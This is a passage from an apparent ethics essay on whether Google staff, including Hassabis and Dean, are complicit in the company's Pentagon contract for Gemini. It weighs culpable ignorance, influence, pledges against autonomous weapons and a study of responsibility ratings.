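Turner argues that Google can't escape responsibility by not knowing what the Pentagon does with Gemini: "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". A company that runs a model on its own computers can normally check what its customers ask for. Turner guesses that Google instead installs servers inside a secure government network that sends nothing back to Google. If so, Google is in much the same position as a developer who releases a model for anyone to download, except that Google knows who the customer is.

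There is a good case that Google's ignorance is culpable, and so no excuse on Lepora and Goodin's view. Google agreed to terms under which it would learn very little. According to Turner, Google requires a contract's benefits to substantially outweigh its harms, but it can't judge this for uses that nobody will describe to it. The appeal to many uses is also weaker here, because the customer is a military and can be expected to use the model in war.

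Armies have good reasons to keep mission details secret, so Google can't follow each use. But secrecy doesn't explain why Google accepted the contract without binding limits, since it could have insisted on excluding some uses before signing. Turner's proposal also included audits that would respect classification, so some people with the right clearance could have checked.

But even when ignorance takes the place of the knowledge that complicity requires, there must still be a wrong. If the Pentagon never misuses Gemini, Google will have taken a risk that harmed nobody. Outsiders may never find out whether the Pentagon has misused it. Turner points out that even Anthropic's chief executive doesn't know whether Claude played any part in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

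Most employees did not agree to the contract. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues had never heard of it because Google hadn't clearly told them. Their ignorance wasn't deliberate, and someone who first learns of the contract from a newspaper isn't to blame for the work she did before then. But the reported terms have been public since April, and an engineer who improves Gemini now and chooses not to read them has less excuse than a colleague who never had the chance.

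### What a seat at the table should produce

Hassabis once tried to make DeepMind partly independent of Google, with its own legal structure and a board to oversee it. Pichai refused. Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted to guarantee safety in a way that didn't depend on trust, and later decided to build "real trust" so that he would have a say when a safety issue came up. He also came to doubt that a governance board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch". On military work, he argues that Google has to work with governments so that democratic values win out. He has also said that "nothing's changed" about Google's principles. Turner finds that impossible to reconcile with the removal of the limits in 2025.

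Turner judges the value of a seat at the table by its results. Hassabis had one for this contract, and the staff who raised ethical concerns got no binding concession. Turner thinks a person in that seat faces the same pressure as a board, and is also tempted by company shares, friendships and a flattering self-image.

How much the contract tells us about Hassabis's influence depends on what an influential person could have achieved. Suppose we start out undecided about whether he had real influence. If he did, the chance of at least one binding limit was 60 per cent, and if he didn't, it was 10 per cent. The contract has none, so

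chance that he had influence = (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 31 per cent

If the Pentagon was so opposed to binding limits that even an influential person had only a 15 per cent chance of getting one, the result is 49 per cent, and we learn almost nothing from the contract. The same caution applies to Turner's inference that Dean never threatened to leave. Turner's best answer is that OpenAI seems to have got firmer terms from the Pentagon, so it was not completely inflexible. Someone with enough influence could also have persuaded Google not to sign at all.

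When staff influence Google from within, their success can also be hard for outsiders to see, because it may consist of contracts that Google never made. Turner himself mentions that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. He calls that good, but adds that such a review works only when the company knows it is dealing with weapons, and it would not learn this from a contract for all lawful uses.

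Turner is right that people who stay to have influence should be able to say what would count as failure. Otherwise, someone can keep justifying her job by influence she never uses. One contract may be too little evidence to condemn the strategy, but a person who stays could decide now which further concession would make her leave, and tell someone she trusts.

His alternative was a seven-person review body, chosen by the chief scientist, to advise on government contracts. Google's executives could overrule it, but they would have to disclose this to all AI staff in a yearly report. The plan also relies on personal trust, since it depends on who the chief scientist is. Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead it, and he left Google five months later.

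Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day on 5 August. He wrote to staff that human-level AI was close and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

### What a pledge adds

Dean and Hassabis had promised in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, whereas Liguori's objection didn't rest on any promise. A pledge gives a person an additional reason to refuse and gives other people a reason to rely on her, but it doesn't increase her contribution to what the Pentagon does. Some DeepMind staff presumably joined partly because of what its leaders had promised.

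Neither man clearly broke the pledge by staying. The contract covers a general model, and the parties agreed that nobody should use the model for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The anonymous DeepMind researcher said that today's language models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone, though he worried about the precedent for later models. Turner replies that Google's work looks very much like support, because the company is building the best AI it can for a military that wants autonomous weapons, and it has given up the power to restrict how the military uses that AI.

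"Support" is a vague word, and the people who wrote the pledge may have meant more direct help. But a signatory can't use that vagueness to keep both the credit for signing and the freedom to do as he likes. Turner says a signatory has three honest options: explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, say he no longer holds it, or resign. The first two are much easier than resigning. He also warns that if people quietly abandon a pledge, their next one will be less credible.

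Turner later added a note to his essay saying that Dean had honoured his pledge by leaving, though he acknowledged that no public information links the departure to the contract. Even if Dean left for another reason, he stopped contributing to Gemini, which Turner thought the pledge required. But in that case, nobody at Google or the Pentagon would have had reason to see his departure as an objection.

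### Influence and the duty to object

Turner asked more of Dean than of other colleagues because Dean had more influence. *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) tested whether people hold influential members of a group more responsible for what the group does. Each of its three experiments had 50 participants, who rated responsibility from 0 to 10.

In the first, five members of a club voted on a proposal, and others could sometimes see one member's vote before casting their own. The second used gears in a toy instead of voters, and some gears could turn others. In the third, a mentor advised other members before everyone voted in private. Every person or gear that participants rated had contributed directly to the outcome in the same way.

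| Experiment | Could influence others | Open to influence | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible votes | 8.34 if aware of it, 7.90 if not | 8.17 | 7.57 |
| Gears | 8.43 | 7.15 | 6.73 |
| Advice | 8.29 | 7.14 | 7.32 |

Participants consistently rated people who could influence others as more responsible than people who acted independently. Mentors' ratings also rose with the number of people who followed their advice, from 7.86 when nobody did to 8.47 when everybody did. Participants held voters more responsible if they knew that others could see their vote, which fits the idea that foreseeability matters. That finding is less secure, because when Hu and colleagues reanalysed the first experiment more strictly, only the gap between influential and independent voters clearly remained.

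If people judge Google staff the same way, they will hold Dean more responsible than an engineer who wrote the same amount of code, because colleagues follow his example. But the differences are mostly about one point out of ten, and the votes concerned harmless club proposals. The experiments also measure responsibility for what a person has done, whereas Turner's complaint is about what Dean didn't do. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowing about one's influence may create a duty to use it, but leave this for future research.

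Influence probably does enlarge the duty, at least for someone who already contributes to the work. If an objection from Dean was far more likely to change the contract than one from Liguori, and he had no more to lose by objecting, he had a stronger reason to object. He probably had less to lose. Turner notes that any technology company would have wanted to hire Dean. Liguori told the BBC that staff fear retaliation, and that in principle her contract forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Google replies that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

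Dean did use some of his influence when he signed the brief for Anthropic, publicly breaking with his company's silence, and Turner respects him for it. Whether he also had a duty to threaten to resign depends on how likely the threat was to work, which outsiders can't judge well. Google would also have had to believe him, and a senior person can't threaten to leave over every disagreement.

A person with influence can fail in a duty to help prevent a wrong without sharing responsibility for the wrong itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, did not build Gemini. In February, Turner asked him at a conference to support Anthropic publicly. By Turner's account, Russell agreed to try if he had time, and the association he leads promised its members a poll, but neither a statement nor the poll appeared. Perhaps Russell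 should have done more, given what he had said on stage. But on Lepora and Goodin's view, he can't be complicit in Google's contract because he contributed nothing to it.

Staff who have little influence individually can combine it. While Google was negotiating, an engineer who stayed and signed the letter could help to stop the contract in Nefsky's sense, because enough people might still have objected. Once Google had signed the contract, staying and objecting could help only with something still undecided, such as its renewal or the terms of the next one. The union campaign gives people a way to do that without resigning. Its members still improve Google's models in the meantime, so they need some reason to think the campaign might succeed.
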